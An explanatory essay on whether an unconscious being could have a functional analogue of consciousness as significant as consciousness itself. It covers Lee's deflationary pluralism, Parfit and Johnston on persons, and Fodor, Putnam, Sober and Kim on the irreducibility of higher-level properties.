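# Functional analogues of consciousness and the irreducibility of higher-level properties

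## What is a functional analogue of consciousness, and what makes a property irreducible?

A subject has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be that subject, such as something it is like to smell coffee or have a toothache. Philosophers of mind have long debated whether phenomenal consciousness reduces to the physical workings of the brain. Philosophers of science have a parallel debate about higher-level properties, such as being a predator, remembering a face or being money. These properties belong to complex systems and are studied in biology, psychology and economics, but fundamental physics never mentions them. Many philosophers hold that they do not reduce to physical properties either. Both debates bear on creatures unlike us. If irreducible properties are common in nature, a being that lacks consciousness might still have an irreducible property of its own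 that does for it what consciousness does for humans.

Suppose that consciousness in humans is a particular way of combining information. Neurons across the brain fire in step, about forty times a second, which lets separate faculties such as sight, hearing and memory pool their information. Now suppose that an alien also pools information from its separate faculties, with much the same broad effect on what it learns and does. It has nothing like neurons firing in step and uses an entirely different mechanism. Suppose also that there is nothing it is like to be this alien, so it is not conscious. What does it have instead of consciousness?

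The case comes from Lee's *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness* (2012), a draft of the chapter that Lee (2018) published in *Blockheads!*, a volume of essays on the philosopher Ned Block. The neuroscience is there only to give consciousness some definite physical nature, and its details don't matter. The assumption that the alien is not conscious matters more, and some people would reject it. Eric Schwitzgebel observes in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025) that most scientists and philosophers of mind think consciousness could occur in more than one kind of physical system. Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, argues that any system with the right functional organisation has the same sort of experience, whatever its material. Neither position quite rules the alien out. Someone could accept that consciousness can occur in silicon but deny that it occurs in this alien,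 and since the alien matches humans only in broad outline, it may lack the organisation that Chalmers has in mind. But Lee stipulates that the alien is not conscious, so any conclusion about it depends on such a creature being possible.

### What the alien has

"Consciousness" has other uses in ordinary speech. A patient under anaesthetic loses consciousness in the sense of being awake, and someone who dislikes being photographed is self-conscious. The alien lacks only phenomenal consciousness, so it may well be awake and may keep track of its own states. Chalmers's "easy" problems are to explain how a brain processes stimulation, integrates information and produces reports on its internal states. The hard problem is to explain why an inner life accompanies any of this. The alien does everything that the easy problems cover, but it has no inner life.

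The easy problems all concern functional role: what causes a state, what the state causes, and how it interacts with other states. A burglar alarm's armed state has such a role. Typing in a code causes it, and while it lasts, opening a window sets off the siren. Pain also has a role, since it makes people wince and moan unless a stronger desire holds them back. According to functionalism, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism*, a creature is in pain if and only if it is in some state that plays the pain role. The stimulation of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, might play it in a human, and a silicon-based state might play it in a Martian. A functionalist about consciousness who accepted a broad description of its role would conclude that the alien is conscious after all, but the example assumes that playing this broad role is not enough for consciousness.

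A functional analogue of consciousness is a property whose functional role in a system resembles the role of consciousness in humans, whether or not the system is conscious. Feathers are a functional analogue of fur in the same sense, because they keep an owl warm much as fur keeps a fox warm. Lee calls the analogues of consciousness "consciousness-like" properties. The definition leaves open how close the resemblance has to be, and Lee notes more than one way to set the standard. One standard requires an analogue to match only what everybody knows about conscious states, for instance that people avoid what hurts them. Another requires it to match what research has found, perhaps that the perceptual systems pass a selection of their output into a short-term store, from which memory and action then draw, so a creature could meet the first standard and fail the second.

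The alien has two properties that could count as analogues of consciousness. The first is the broad property of integrating information by some mechanism or other, which humans also have. This property cannot be consciousness itself, because the alien would then be conscious. The second is the narrower property of integrating information by the alien's particular mechanism, which humans lack, just as the alien lacks synchronised firing. The narrower property makes for a more interesting comparison, because each species then has a property that the other lacks, and the two properties serve similar functions.

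An analogue of consciousness may be less significant than consciousness or equally significant. Lee calls a being quasi-conscious if it has an analogue that is as significant as consciousness in some stated respect, such as how deep a division the property marks in nature, what it puts its owner in a position to know, or how much its owner counts morally. Lee's thesis, deflationary pluralism, is that consciousness is one of several roughly equally significant properties with similar roles. He defends it on the assumption that consciousness reduces to something physical. The idea that the alien's property might be irreducible starts from a different assumption and needs different terms.

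### Definition, supervenience and multiple realizability

A real definition states what a property is in terms of more basic properties. Being a vixen is being a female fox, as anyone who knows the word knows. Being water is being H2O, which is an equally good definition, but it took chemistry to discover it. Reductive materialism is the view that consciousness has a real definition in non-mental terms. Lee stresses that reflection alone may not reveal this definition, and he thinks it would most likely describe a structure or an organisation, not a particular stuff. In the example, to be conscious is to integrate information by synchronised firing, and people could always have been conscious without suspecting that this is what consciousness is.

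Anti-reductionism about the high-level sciences denies that the properties these sciences study are identical with, or definable by, the properties of physics. It usually accepts that they depend on physics, and philosophers usually state this dependence in terms of supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same pattern of colours and shapes as the original, so the pattern supervenes on the microphysical properties of the canvas. Being a genuine El Greco does not supervene on those properties, since the forgery matches the original in every microphysical detail. It depends on facts beyond the object, just as whether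 a piece of paper is a US dollar depends on who printed it and where, an example from the entry on supervenience in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

Almost everybody, including Cartesian dualists, accepts that the mental supervenes on the physical in some form, meaning that two things cannot differ mentally without differing physically. They disagree about whether this is impossible only under our laws of nature or in every possible world. Chalmers thinks that our laws rule out a zombie, a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience, but that one could exist in a world with different laws. A materialist thinks that no possible world contains one. Supervenience alone is therefore a poor way to sort views about the mind.

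Supervenience is also blunt because it describes two things as varying together without explaining why. A circle's area supervenes on its radius, and its radius supervenes on its area, though they cannot each be the source of the other. The fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on the colour of someone's shirt, simply because the arithmetic never varies. A property that reduces to physical properties also supervenes on them. But if reduction requires identity, as philosophers commonly suppose, a property could supervene on physical properties with the strictest necessity and still not reduce to them. This is the position that anti-reductionists about the sciences want to defend for higher-level properties.

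The best-known reason to think that a property falls into the gap is multiple realizability, the possibility that different physical arrangements can produce the same higher-level property. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time, but there is little point in looking for a shared physical feature that makes them timekeepers. Philosophers have mostly applied the idea to the mind. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* is pain, with one kind of brain state producing it in one species and a different kind in others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* shows that theses of the same form also cover chemical, biological and social types. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*, memory is probably multiply realizable and water is not, and in recent years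 critics have examined the neuroscience and argued that many supposed cases are not genuine.

Two clocks share one property, which different mechanisms produce. The human and the alien also share a property, the broad one of integrating information, and it is multiply realizable if anything is. But consciousness and the alien's analogue are two different properties, and the example shows only that they have similar roles. If they were a single property realized in two ways, the alien would be conscious rather than have an analogue of consciousness.

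### Green, grue and two kinds of abundance

Whether a property is reducible is a separate question from whether it is basic. To address the second question, philosophers use the idea of a natural property, one that marks an objective similarity between things. The standard example contrasts green with "grue", a predicate that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented in the 1950s. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. An emerald in a museum today is grue, and so is a sapphire that stays in the ground until after the date. Being grue does not make the two stones alike, whereas two green things do seem to be alike in some way, so green is the more natural property.

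David Armstrong and David Lewis gave the idea its modern form. Armstrong believed in universals, entities that are wholly present in each thing that has them. He thought there were roughly only as many as are needed to ground the real resemblances and causal powers of things. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, lists some properties that would not count as universals on Armstrong's theory, including being golden or wooden, being owned by Fred, and being grue. Lewis suspended judgement on universals but wanted to keep the distinction between these properties and the ones that ground resemblance and causal powers. He took a property to be any class of things, and called a small minority of properties natural. The perfectly natural ones are the basic ones, and finding them is mainly the job of physics. Electric charge might be an example. Other properties are natural to a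 degree, which Lewis later proposed to measure by how short a definition the property has in perfectly natural terms. Being charged is therefore more natural than being charged and not part of a fish, a comparison from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*.

The philosopher Theodore Sider pointed out a problem with this measure. Green and grue may both need infinitely long definitions in the language of fundamental physics, in which case the measure can't distinguish them, even though they were the example used to introduce the idea. Some philosophers distrust the idea itself and suspect that we are reading our own interests into the world. Dorr and Hawthorne report in *Naturalness* that these philosophers see its popularity as a grave turn for the worse in metaphysics. They may be right, but asking whether the alien's property is as basic as consciousness already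 relies on a distinction of this sort, so anyone who rejects the distinction would have to give up the question too.

Properties on Lewis's account are also "abundant" in a sense that can cause trouble, because every class of things counts as a property. From n things one can form 2ⁿ classes, so ten objects already yield 1,024 properties. Lewis guessed that there are at least beth-2 things, counting merely possible ones. The beth numbers are sizes of infinity: beth-0 is the size of the set of whole numbers, and each later one is 2 raised to the power of the one before. There are therefore at least beth-3 properties, and most of them are arbitrary groupings. The class that contains the alien, Mars and every teapot is a property on this view, and any two things share infinitely many such properties. The alien therefore shares infinitely many properties with a conscious human, but also with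 a teapot.

Armstrong objected to this generosity, and in *Universals* he calls philosophers who unreflectively put classes in the place of properties "immoderate Nominalists". That dispute can be set aside here, because abundance in Lewis's sense has no bearing on whether anything is irreducible. Grue is a property on Lewis's scheme, yet it is reducible, since the definition above gives it in terms of green, blue, observation and a date. The claim that matters for the alien is that there are very many *irreducible* properties, which is controversial in a way that counting classes is not. Chalmers, for example, argues that almost everything in the world can be reductively explained and that consciousness may be the exception. Whether his view conflicts with that claim depends on what "irreducible" means, since one might explain in physical terms why there are predators without holding that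 being a predator is a physical property.

### Heavyweight and lightweight irreducibility

A property is irreducible in the heavyweight sense if it is basic, meaning that it has no real definition and is perfectly natural. If consciousness is irreducible in this sense, it is a basic property like charge and mass. It may still supervene on the physical, since certain physical arrangements might produce consciousness in every possible world. Even then, a complete description of the world would have to include consciousness as well as physics.

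A property has the weaker, lightweight kind of irreducibility if it is distinct from every physical property but exists wholly because of physical facts and adds nothing basic to them. Being a predator is a plausible candidate. Spiders and sharks are both predators, but it is hard to think of a physical property that all predators share and nothing else has. Yet an animal's body, habits and diet are enough to make it a predator. A reductionist may doubt that a property can be distinct from the physical and add nothing to it, so the definition alone does not show that any property is irreducible in this way.

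Lee's draft uses the demanding notion. He counts a view of consciousness as anti-reductionist only if it makes some phenomenal properties perfectly natural, and he says that such a view is compatible with supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on natural properties suggests that dualism might plausibly be defined as the view that some mental properties are perfectly natural. Such a view makes a much stronger claim than most philosophers of science do when they call psychology or economics irreducible. Jerry Fodor, who made the most influential case for that kind of irreducibility, did not claim that money is a fundamental property. Armstrong may come closer to the demanding notion. Lee reads him as counting being a tree and being human as natural properties in their own right. But Lewis reports that Armstrong agrees that sentences about redness or humility do not refer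 to universals in any straightforward way, which suggests a more cautious position.

Suppose the alien's way of integrating information is not identical with any physical property and cannot be defined in physical terms. Is it a basic addition to the world, as dualists believe consciousness is, or is it irreducible only in the way that being a predator is? If many properties are irreducible in the second, weaker way, is consciousness one of them?

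## If consciousness is reducible, does it have equals?

Lee's argument about the alien assumes reductive materialism, on which neither consciousness nor the alien's analogue is irreducible in any sense. This leaves open whether consciousness stands out among complicated physical properties or has equals.

Many people would say that consciousness stands out. In a passage that Lee discusses, the philosopher Galen Strawson calls the line between beings with experience and everything else arguably "the most important theoretical line to be drawn in the whole of reality". A dualist can easily defend this view, because dualists hold that consciousness is one of the world's basic ingredients. Lee thinks that a materialist cannot, and that many materialists, including Block, may not have noticed how much of Strawson's picture they would have to give up.

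Deflationary pluralism is compatible with consciousness being highly significant, provided that other properties could be about as significant. Lee does not claim that consciousness is unimportant, though some philosophers hold views of that kind. On one such view, consciousness has no effects and so explains nothing about what people do. On another, conscious states have nothing deep in common, and "consciousness" is like "jade", a single name that turned out to cover two different minerals. Fred Dretske, another philosopher of mind, thought it obvious that consciousness matters to behaviour, since people who lost it would keep bumping into things. Lee can accept this and still hold that an unconscious creature might have some other state that stops it from bumping into things.

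### Lobsters, levels and aliens

The rivals to consciousness that Lee considers fall into three families. Those in the first family differ from consciousness only in where their boundaries lie. Suppose lobsters are just barely conscious, and another community has a word that works very much like our word "conscious" but has a slightly higher boundary that excludes lobsters. Both communities accept the sentence "if lobsters feel conscious pain, it is wrong to boil them alive", but as the other community uses it, the sentence gives them no reason to stop boiling lobsters. On the commonsense view, they have overlooked something. A pluralist about boundaries replies that they have overlooked nothing, because their word picks out a property just as significant as ours.

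Lee expects most materialists to accept this on reflection, since it is hard to see how such a slight difference could make one property much less significant than the other. A materialist could resist by finding a sharp break in nature exactly where consciousness ends. But the physical quantities that consciousness presumably depends on vary continuously, and any sharp line through them would probably be arbitrary.

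Other rivals belong to different levels of description. In the example, consciousness is the integration of information by synchronised firing. The same brain can be described more abstractly, as integrating information by some means or other, or in more detail, by specifying which cells take part and what chemicals pass between them. A conscious person has all of these properties at once. According to a pluralist about levels, no level is special, including the one at which consciousness is found.

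The remaining family consists of alien realizations, such as the alien's own mechanism for pooling information, which humans lack altogether.

Someone could accept that consciousness has alien rivals but deny that it has rivals at other levels. Everest is the highest mountain on Earth, but other planets may have mountains that are as high or higher. Similarly, consciousness might be by far the most significant property of its kind that humans have, while some property of an alien is equally significant. A pluralist about levels denies that consciousness stands out even among human properties. This claim is bolder in one respect, because it concerns brains that we can study, so neuroscientists' findings could count against it.

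### The master argument

Lee offers a single pattern of argument for all these forms of pluralism. In outline, it goes like this:

1. If reductive materialism is true, consciousness is a complex physical property.
2. People cannot discover the nature of such a property by introspection.
3. How significant a complex property is depends on its nature, perhaps together with the physical circumstances in which it occurs.
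4. So, if reductive materialism is true, someone who knows that nature from the outside can judge the significance of consciousness better than someone who merely has it.
5. Judged from the outside, some properties other than consciousness appear equally significant.
6. So, if reductive materialism is true, we have reason to accept deflationary pluralism.

The first premise only states what Lee means by reductive materialism, where "physical" is used broadly to include functional properties. Anyone who doubts that reflection alone could reveal the definition of consciousness should find the premise about introspection acceptable. It follows, rather oddly, that a scientist who had never had an experience might know better than conscious people what consciousness is.

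Lee asks us to imagine extremely intelligent observers who lack consciousness and have never introspected, so all their ideas about mental states come from theory. They know everything about how human brains and the unconscious alien work, and they find a different mechanism for pooling information in each. Lee thinks they would be unlikely to conclude that one of these mechanisms marks a great divide in nature and the other does not, or to pick out one level of description of the human brain as the level that counts. The observers would not have to work out which property humans call "consciousness", because if none of the properties they find stands out, consciousness doesn't either.

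A natural objection is that these observers lack what they would need to judge. Schwitzgebel expresses the conviction behind this objection in *AI Mimics and AI Children*, where he says that when we think about his examples, consciousness is the one obvious property that "blazes out a bright red this-is-it". He does not think it matters that nobody can yet define it or break it down into simpler parts.

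Lee answers that having a complex property is a poor way to learn about its nature. Nobody found out what livers do by having one, for example. The comparison is not entirely fair, since people at least seem to be directly aware of their experiences but not of their livers. Still, Schwitzgebel's observation supports a weaker claim than Strawson's. It suggests that consciousness is easy to pick out among the properties humans have, but it doesn't compare consciousness with the alien's property. Block called his published reply "Geoff Lee's Hegemony of the Third Person" (2019), so he presumably also saw the preference for an outside view as the central issue.

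### Judging from the top and from the bottom

Lee distinguishes two ways of judging significance, top-down and bottom-up. A top-down theorist begins with the conviction that consciousness is uniquely significant. If scientists then show that consciousness is synchronised firing, she concludes that the firing is uniquely significant. A bottom-up theorist begins with the firing, sees nothing uniquely significant about it, and concludes that consciousness is less special than it seemed. Both inferences are valid, because if consciousness and synchronised firing are the same property, they cannot differ in significance. The dispute is about which starting point deserves more trust. Lee is willing to presume our convictions are right until there is evidence against them. But he thinks a full account of the physical property should support them, and that we should reconsider them if it does not.

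Some stories seem to support the top-down theorist. In Philip Pullman's trilogy *His Dark Materials*, consciousness somehow depends on a golden dust, and the heroine, Lyra, tries to stop the dust from leaking out of the world. It would be perverse of her to decide that consciousness is not worth saving if it reduces to dust. Lee replies that readers imagine the dust producing consciousness, and can hardly imagine it being consciousness. The story is therefore implicitly dualist. In a dualist world consciousness would be a basic property, so the bottom-up method would also show it to be special.

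This resolves the dust example, but it also suggests that stories are of limited use here. If people can hardly imagine any physical thing literally being consciousness, their reactions to most of these stories, possibly including the one about the alien, may depend on an unspoken dualism.

Lee finds a more serious objection, about truth, in Hawthorne's *Craziness and Metasemantics* (2007). If truth is a complex relation between sentences or thoughts and the state of the world, we can change a detail of its definition to define a near-copy, truth*, which holds of almost the same sentences. An outsider who looked only at the two definitions might see no reason to care about one more than the other. But a man who hears that his hair is on fire wants to know whether this is true, not whether it is true*, because a false sentence can be true*. Hawthorne concludes that people can see why truth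 matters more than truth* only from the inside, as users of the concept, and he thinks that something similar holds for belief and knowledge. A top-down theorist would want to say the same about consciousness.

Lee does not work through the case of truth, and says that each concept would need its own investigation. He replies in general terms that if a property's significance depends on its definition and its physical surroundings, then someone who knows both must be in an excellent position to judge that significance. He adds that it's hard to see how the supposed insight from the inside would work, which is a fair challenge. But his general reply mostly repeats the premise that significance depends on a property's nature, which his opponent would deny. By Lee's account, Hawthorne is willing to treat the naturalness of higher-level properties as basic and not explained by anything else,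 so he has no reason to grant the premise.

There may be a better reply to the example. The man cares whether "my hair is on fire" is true because he cares about his hair, and the sentence is true exactly when his hair is on fire. An unconscious observer who knew what the man cared about could see that truth tracks it and truth* does not, so the example does not require any special insight from the inside. The observer does have to know what people need and want, as well as how truth is defined, but this is a small concession because Lee already allows the observer to consider a property's surroundings. It also doesn't obviously help someone who thinks that consciousness outranks the alien's property, because the alien's needs are equally part of that property's surroundings.

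### The comparison with personal identity

Lee compares his position with Derek Parfit's view that a person's continued existence consists in physical and psychological connections between earlier and later times. Suppose a machine records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body, and builds a perfect replica on Mars. Parfit thought that someone who knew about all the connections would already know what was going to happen, and that saying whether the person on Mars is the traveller or someone else would only add a description of it. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, he says that personal identity lacks the rational and moral importance people usually give it, and that psychological continuity can have some of this importance, whatever causes it. The traveller might therefore cease to exist and still have something about as good as survival. Lee holds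 that a being could likewise fail to be conscious and have something about as good as consciousness.

Parfit was concerned with what matters in practice, whereas Lee is also concerned with how deep a division consciousness marks in nature and what it allows people to know. Parfit replaced identity with psychological continuity, which he thought was what really mattered. Lee offers no replacement for consciousness, since he thinks nothing has the outstanding position that people gave it.

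Parfit refused to extend his view this way. He imagined a creature very unlike us, perhaps an insect or an extraterrestrial, that wriggles vigorously after an injury. He thought that even if we knew everything about its behaviour and physiology, it could not be a merely verbal question whether it was in great pain or felt nothing. Lee expects many materialists to share this feeling but thinks they are mistaken to, because no complex material property could make the difference as deep as Parfit took it to be. If Lee is right, Parfit's treatment of persons and his remarks about pain are hard to combine, at least for a materialist.

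Lee credits the philosopher Mark Johnston with drawing nearly the same distinction between top-down and bottom-up judgement in a 1997 paper about Parfit. Johnston used it to defend the ordinary view of persons. Parfit had argued that if identity consists in certain connections, only the connections can matter. Johnston replied that the same reasoning would imply that nothing matters. If materialism is true, for example, a friendship consists in the behaviour of an enormous number of particles. That behaviour does not matter in itself, so by Parfit's reasoning the friendship would not matter either. Johnston preferred to say that the particles matter because of what they make up.

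Lee's argument does not assume that a whole cannot be more significant than its parts, so this is not a powerful objection to it. He says a property's significance depends on its whole nature, including how its parts are organised. A friendship can therefore matter a great deal although no particle does. Lee would only add that a slightly different organisation, or an alien one, might matter as much.

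Johnston also argues that there are no "personites", which would be like persons but not last as long. An example would be a thing that shares a woman's body and thoughts from her birth until next Tuesday and then ceases to exist, while she lives on. He argues that if personites existed, they would have the same moral status as persons, which he finds untenable. Kowalczyk (2022) replies in *Johnston versus Johnston* that this argument fails, and that a plausible ethical theory is possible even if personites do have this status. As in the dispute about consciousness, a theory implies that something familiar has many near-equals, and some philosophers take this as a reason to reject the theory while others accept the implication.

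### Why explanatory importance?

The master argument has a gap, because a property's significance could depend on its nature even if someone who knew that nature couldn't judge the significance. Many materialists already think that the physical facts settle who is conscious, but that nobody could work this out from those facts alone. The significance of consciousness might be equally hard to work out. Lee therefore needs an account of significance that an outside observer could apply, and he develops one in detail only for naturalness, the degree to which a property marks an objective similarity.

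If reductive materialism is true, consciousness is not perfectly natural, so the comparison is between properties that are natural to some lesser degree. What Lee calls high-level nihilism denies that there are such degrees, which implies that labradors are objectively no more alike than grue things. Lee finds this too hard to believe. He thinks Lewis's measure, length of definition, is little better, since it can rank bizarre properties above sensible ones. He also rejects the idea that a higher-level property's naturalness is a basic fact independent of its definition, partly because it is unclear how anyone would discover such facts.

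He settles on the view that a higher-level property is natural to the extent that it matters in causal explanations. Being a labrador helps to explain a dog's coat, its size and its liking for water, whereas being grue explains almost nothing. This view also closes the gap in the argument. Which higher-level causes exist surely depends on what happens at the physical level, so an observer who knew all the physical facts should be able to compare the explanatory importance of consciousness and its rivals.

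Lee admits that nobody knows how to turn this into a proper definition. One difficulty, which he raises but doesn't resolve, is that a property's explanatory importance seems to vary with what we want to explain. A coin's mass explains how fast it sinks in a fountain, and its denomination explains what it will buy. To call either property more important overall, we would have to say that sinking is more worth explaining than buying, or the reverse. We could rank sinking and buying by how much they themselves explain, but the same question would then arise about the things they explain. Lee concedes that if this difficulty can't be overcome, high-level nihilism threatens to return.

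Nihilism would not restore the special position of consciousness, however. It would rule out objective differences of naturalness among all higher-level properties, so consciousness would have far more equals than Lee claims, including the property of being grue. Even if this difficulty is serious for Lee, it does not help defend Strawson's picture.

### Does one level of description win?

Given this account, the next question is whether consciousness is outstandingly important in explaining what people do, or other significant aspects of their lives, such as how they form beliefs and desires. Lee says a proper answer would require a complete account of what happens in the brain during conscious experience, which nobody has. He instead offers a more abstract argument, based on the widely held view that psychologists explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler operations and showing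 how these work together. They can do this in more or less detail, and he thinks each degree of detail has its own advantages.

Suppose a driver fails to notice a cyclist. A general explanation is that only some of what her eyes register passes into a short-term store, and the cyclist was not selected. This explanation applies to any creature with such a store, whatever it is made of. A detailed account of her neurons applies to fewer creatures but gives more information about each case. It might explain, for example, why she misses more cyclists when she is tired. Lee doubts that there is any fact about how to weigh wider coverage against more information. If there is none, no level of explanation is likely to be the best overall, including the level at which consciousness is found.

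Lee's argument gives some reason to expect a tie between levels of explanation, but it does not guarantee one. In other fields, one level sometimes explains better than the rest. Temperature and pressure are enough to explain why a sealed can bursts in a fire, and listing the positions of all the molecules inside would add a vast amount of detail and almost no insight. Psychology might turn out to have a level like that, and Lee claims only to offer a reason for doubting it in advance.

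In a review of *Blockheads!* (2020), Ian Phillips raises a different doubt about treating the levels as equals. He asks why Block, who favours a biological theory of consciousness, should stop at biology, when humans are also made of elementary particles and also process information. Phillips suggests that, other things being equal, we should prefer the most general theory that fits the data. If so, the most abstract level might be preferable to the others.

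But Phillips is asking which theory of consciousness to believe, while Lee is asking which property explains most. For Lee's purposes other things are not equal, because a more general description leaves out detail that has explanatory value. Even if the more general property did explain more, that property would be integrating information by some mechanism or other. The unconscious alien also has it, so this would not show that consciousness, as the example describes it, explains most.

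The argument about alien realizations is simpler and, on the whole, more convincing. If the alien's mechanism does for the alien roughly what synchronised firing does for humans, it should explain about as much of what the alien does. There is no trade-off between the two properties, because each explains the behaviour of a different kind of creature. A critic would have to find something that consciousness explains in us and that no unconscious state could explain in anyone. Lee considers one candidate: when we explain an action by giving the agent's reasons, we make it intelligible as the rational thing to do, and perhaps only a conscious being can act for reasons in this sense. Lee thinks this is the most promising way to make consciousness special, though he doubts that it succeeds. The proposal also replaces a question about causes with one about justification.

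### An admission

In a concession that affects the whole strategy, Lee doubts that people mean explanatory importance when they call consciousness special, and says that he did not mean it himself. He thinks consciousness might still have the kind of significance that interested him even if it had no effects. A dualist can consistently believe that consciousness is a basic property without effects, so being natural and being useful in explanations cannot be the same idea. The claim that the alien's property explains as much as consciousness does may therefore be compatible with common sense.

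This weakens what had seemed the most secure part of the argument. Lee took naturalness to be explanatory importance, which an unconscious observer can assess, so he could say that such an observer can judge how natural consciousness is. But if people mean something else by the significance of consciousness, the observer may be right about its naturalness without answering them. Phillips mentions that consciousness might be a real property but not a scientific kind, like being witty, garish or virtuous. In that case its significance, like the value of wit, might not depend on how much it explains in psychology.

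Lee thinks a materialist who wants to defend common sense may have no better option than to appeal to explanatory importance. She could reject that option, but she would then have to say what other kind of importance a complicated arrangement of matter has that the alien's equally complicated arrangement lacks, and how we know about it. This is a fair challenge, but it does not prove that consciousness has equals. Deflationary pluralism also has some appeal for her. Any physical property that scientists might identify with consciousness will belong to a large family of similar properties, and it can seem arbitrary that this one is consciousness and the others are not. Lee points out that this is much less puzzling if consciousness was never so different from the others. He does not think this explains why there is experience at all.

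Someone who rejects reductive materialism can answer the challenge more directly if consciousness is irreducible in the heavyweight sense, because a basic property has a special place in nature even if it explains nothing. Lightweight irreducibility does not guarantee such a place, since being a predator may also be irreducible in that sense.

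## Are the properties of the high-level sciences irreducible?

Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. The bubbles are carbon dioxide, which is released when baking soda, or sodium bicarbonate, reacts with the hydrogen ions in sour things. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, uses this case to illustrate the simplest way for one science to reduce to another. Each term in the cooks' rule refers to something that chemists also have a term for, and once we match the terms, the rule follows from the laws of chemistry. If we could match "predator" with a term of physics in the same way, being a predator would not be irreducible even in the lightweight sense.

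### Fodor and the trouble with money

The classic argument that such matches are rare comes from Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*. The special sciences are all the sciences other than basic physics. Suppose it is a law of one of them that every S₁ situation brings about an S₂ situation:

(1) S₁x → S₂x

To reduce this law we need two bridge laws, which connect the terms of the special science with terms of physics, and a law of physics that connects the two physical terms:

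(2a) S₁x ⇄ P₁x

(2b) S₂x ⇄ P₂x

(3) P₁x → P₂x

In the kitchen example, with chemistry in place of physics, S₁ is mixing baking soda with something sour and S₂ is bubbling. Fodor reads the double arrow as an identity, so that every event of something's being S₁ is also an event of its being P₁. He does so because a dualist could accept that the two sorts of event always occur together. A special science reduces to physics if this procedure works for all its laws.

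P₁ and P₂ must pick out natural kinds of physics, which not every accurate physical description does. Fodor calls a property a natural kind of a science if, roughly, it figures in that science's laws. Many events are cases of something moving to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, for example, but no science has laws about such events. Fodor admits that his definition is circular, since people who disagree about what is a law will also disagree about what is a natural kind. If reductionism is true, laws of nature must pair every natural kind in economics or psychology with a natural kind in physics.

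Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one is worth more as metal, people keep the valuable coin and spend the other. When the United States replaced its silver quarters with copper and nickel ones in 1965, for example, the silver ones soon vanished from people's change. Fodor is happy to accept that each payment is a physical event and obeys the laws of physics. But people have paid with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills and by signing cheques, and these events have no interesting physical feature in common. A physical description that covered them all would have to be a long disjunction, which lists one sort of physical event after another and joins them with "or" (written ∨):

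(4) Sx ⇄ P₁x ∨ P₂x ∨ … ∨ Pₙx

Fodor imagines an immortal "econophysicist" who waits until the end of the universe and then finds a physical description that fits every payment anyone ever made and nothing else. She still wouldn't have a bridge law, because a law must also cover the payments that people could have made but didn't, and because her description would almost certainly not pick out a natural kind of physics. If it did, Fodor says, that would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". He thinks psychology is probably in the same position, because nervous systems may achieve the same psychological end by different neural means, and computers might have psychological states without having neurons. He presents this as a bet about what scientists will find, not as a proof.

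A reductionist might reply that disjunctions can figure in laws, because if physical laws lead from each realizer of S₁ to some realizer of S₂, then it is also a law that the disjunction of S₁'s realizers leads to the disjunction of S₂'s. Fodor disagrees. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and that friction causes heat. It is true that if either sunlight falls on green plants or friction occurs, then either carbohydrates or heat will result, but he doesn't think this is a law.

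The disjunctions also help to explain why the laws of the special sciences have exceptions. Gresham's law could fail if a flood carried off all the coins before anyone had hoarded any. In Fodor's terms, one of the physical arrangements that realizes the first half of the law does not lead to any that realizes the second, even though the laws of physics still hold. The simple scheme does not allow this, because an exception to (1) would require an exception to a bridge law or to physics itself.

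This is compatible with token physicalism, Fodor's name for the view that every payment and every pain is a physical event. He denies only that economists and physicists sort events into the same groups. He thinks we need special sciences because of how the world is put together, and would need them even if brains and particles were easy to observe.

### Putnam's peg

Even if economics does not reduce to physics, physicists might be able to explain everything that economists explain, but at greater length. In 1975 Hilary Putnam tried to show that the longer explanation can be worse. Suppose a board has a round hole and a square hole, each an inch across. A rigid cube with sides of fifteen-sixteenths of an inch passes through the square hole but not the round one, because each face of the cube measures about 1.3 inches from corner to corner. Someone could instead work out from the positions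 of all the atoms that no path takes this cube through the round hole. Putnam thought that this explanation would hide the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. It would also apply only to this cube and this board, whereas the geometrical explanation covers cubes of wood, steel or glass.

Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, discusses a version of the example and points out that the atomic account also has advantages. It explains why the peg is rigid, and it covers cases in which the peg crumbles or the board splits. The same trade-off between wide coverage and detailed information made Lee doubt whether any level of explanation is best overall. Block also concedes that the example relies mostly on geometry, which makes it closer to mathematics than to an empirical science like psychology.

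The example shows that a short explanation in terms of shape can be better than a complete atomic one, at least for someone who wants to know about pegs in general, but it doesn't show that the atomic explanation fails. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticises the common assumption that multiple realizability refutes two reductionist claims: that physics can explain every particular event that the special sciences can explain, and that it can explain all their laws. The peg gives no reason to reject the first claim, since an explanation can be tediously long and still explain the event.

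### Kim and the case of jade

Jaegwon Kim granted that different physical states realize pain in different species, but he thought most philosophers had drawn the wrong conclusion from this. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), he agrees with Fodor that a list of very different physical states is not a natural kind. He then asks why pain should be a natural kind if the list of states that realize it is not.

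Kim's example is jade, which can be either of two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found every one green. This seems to be excellent evidence for a law that jade is green, but their records show that every piece was jadeite. They therefore have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none about nephrite. Kim concludes that "jade is green" is not projectible, meaning that green samples do not support expecting the next piece to be green in the way they would if the statement were a law. He thinks that only projectible statements can be laws, and therefore that there are no laws about jade as such, only laws about jadeite and laws about nephrite.

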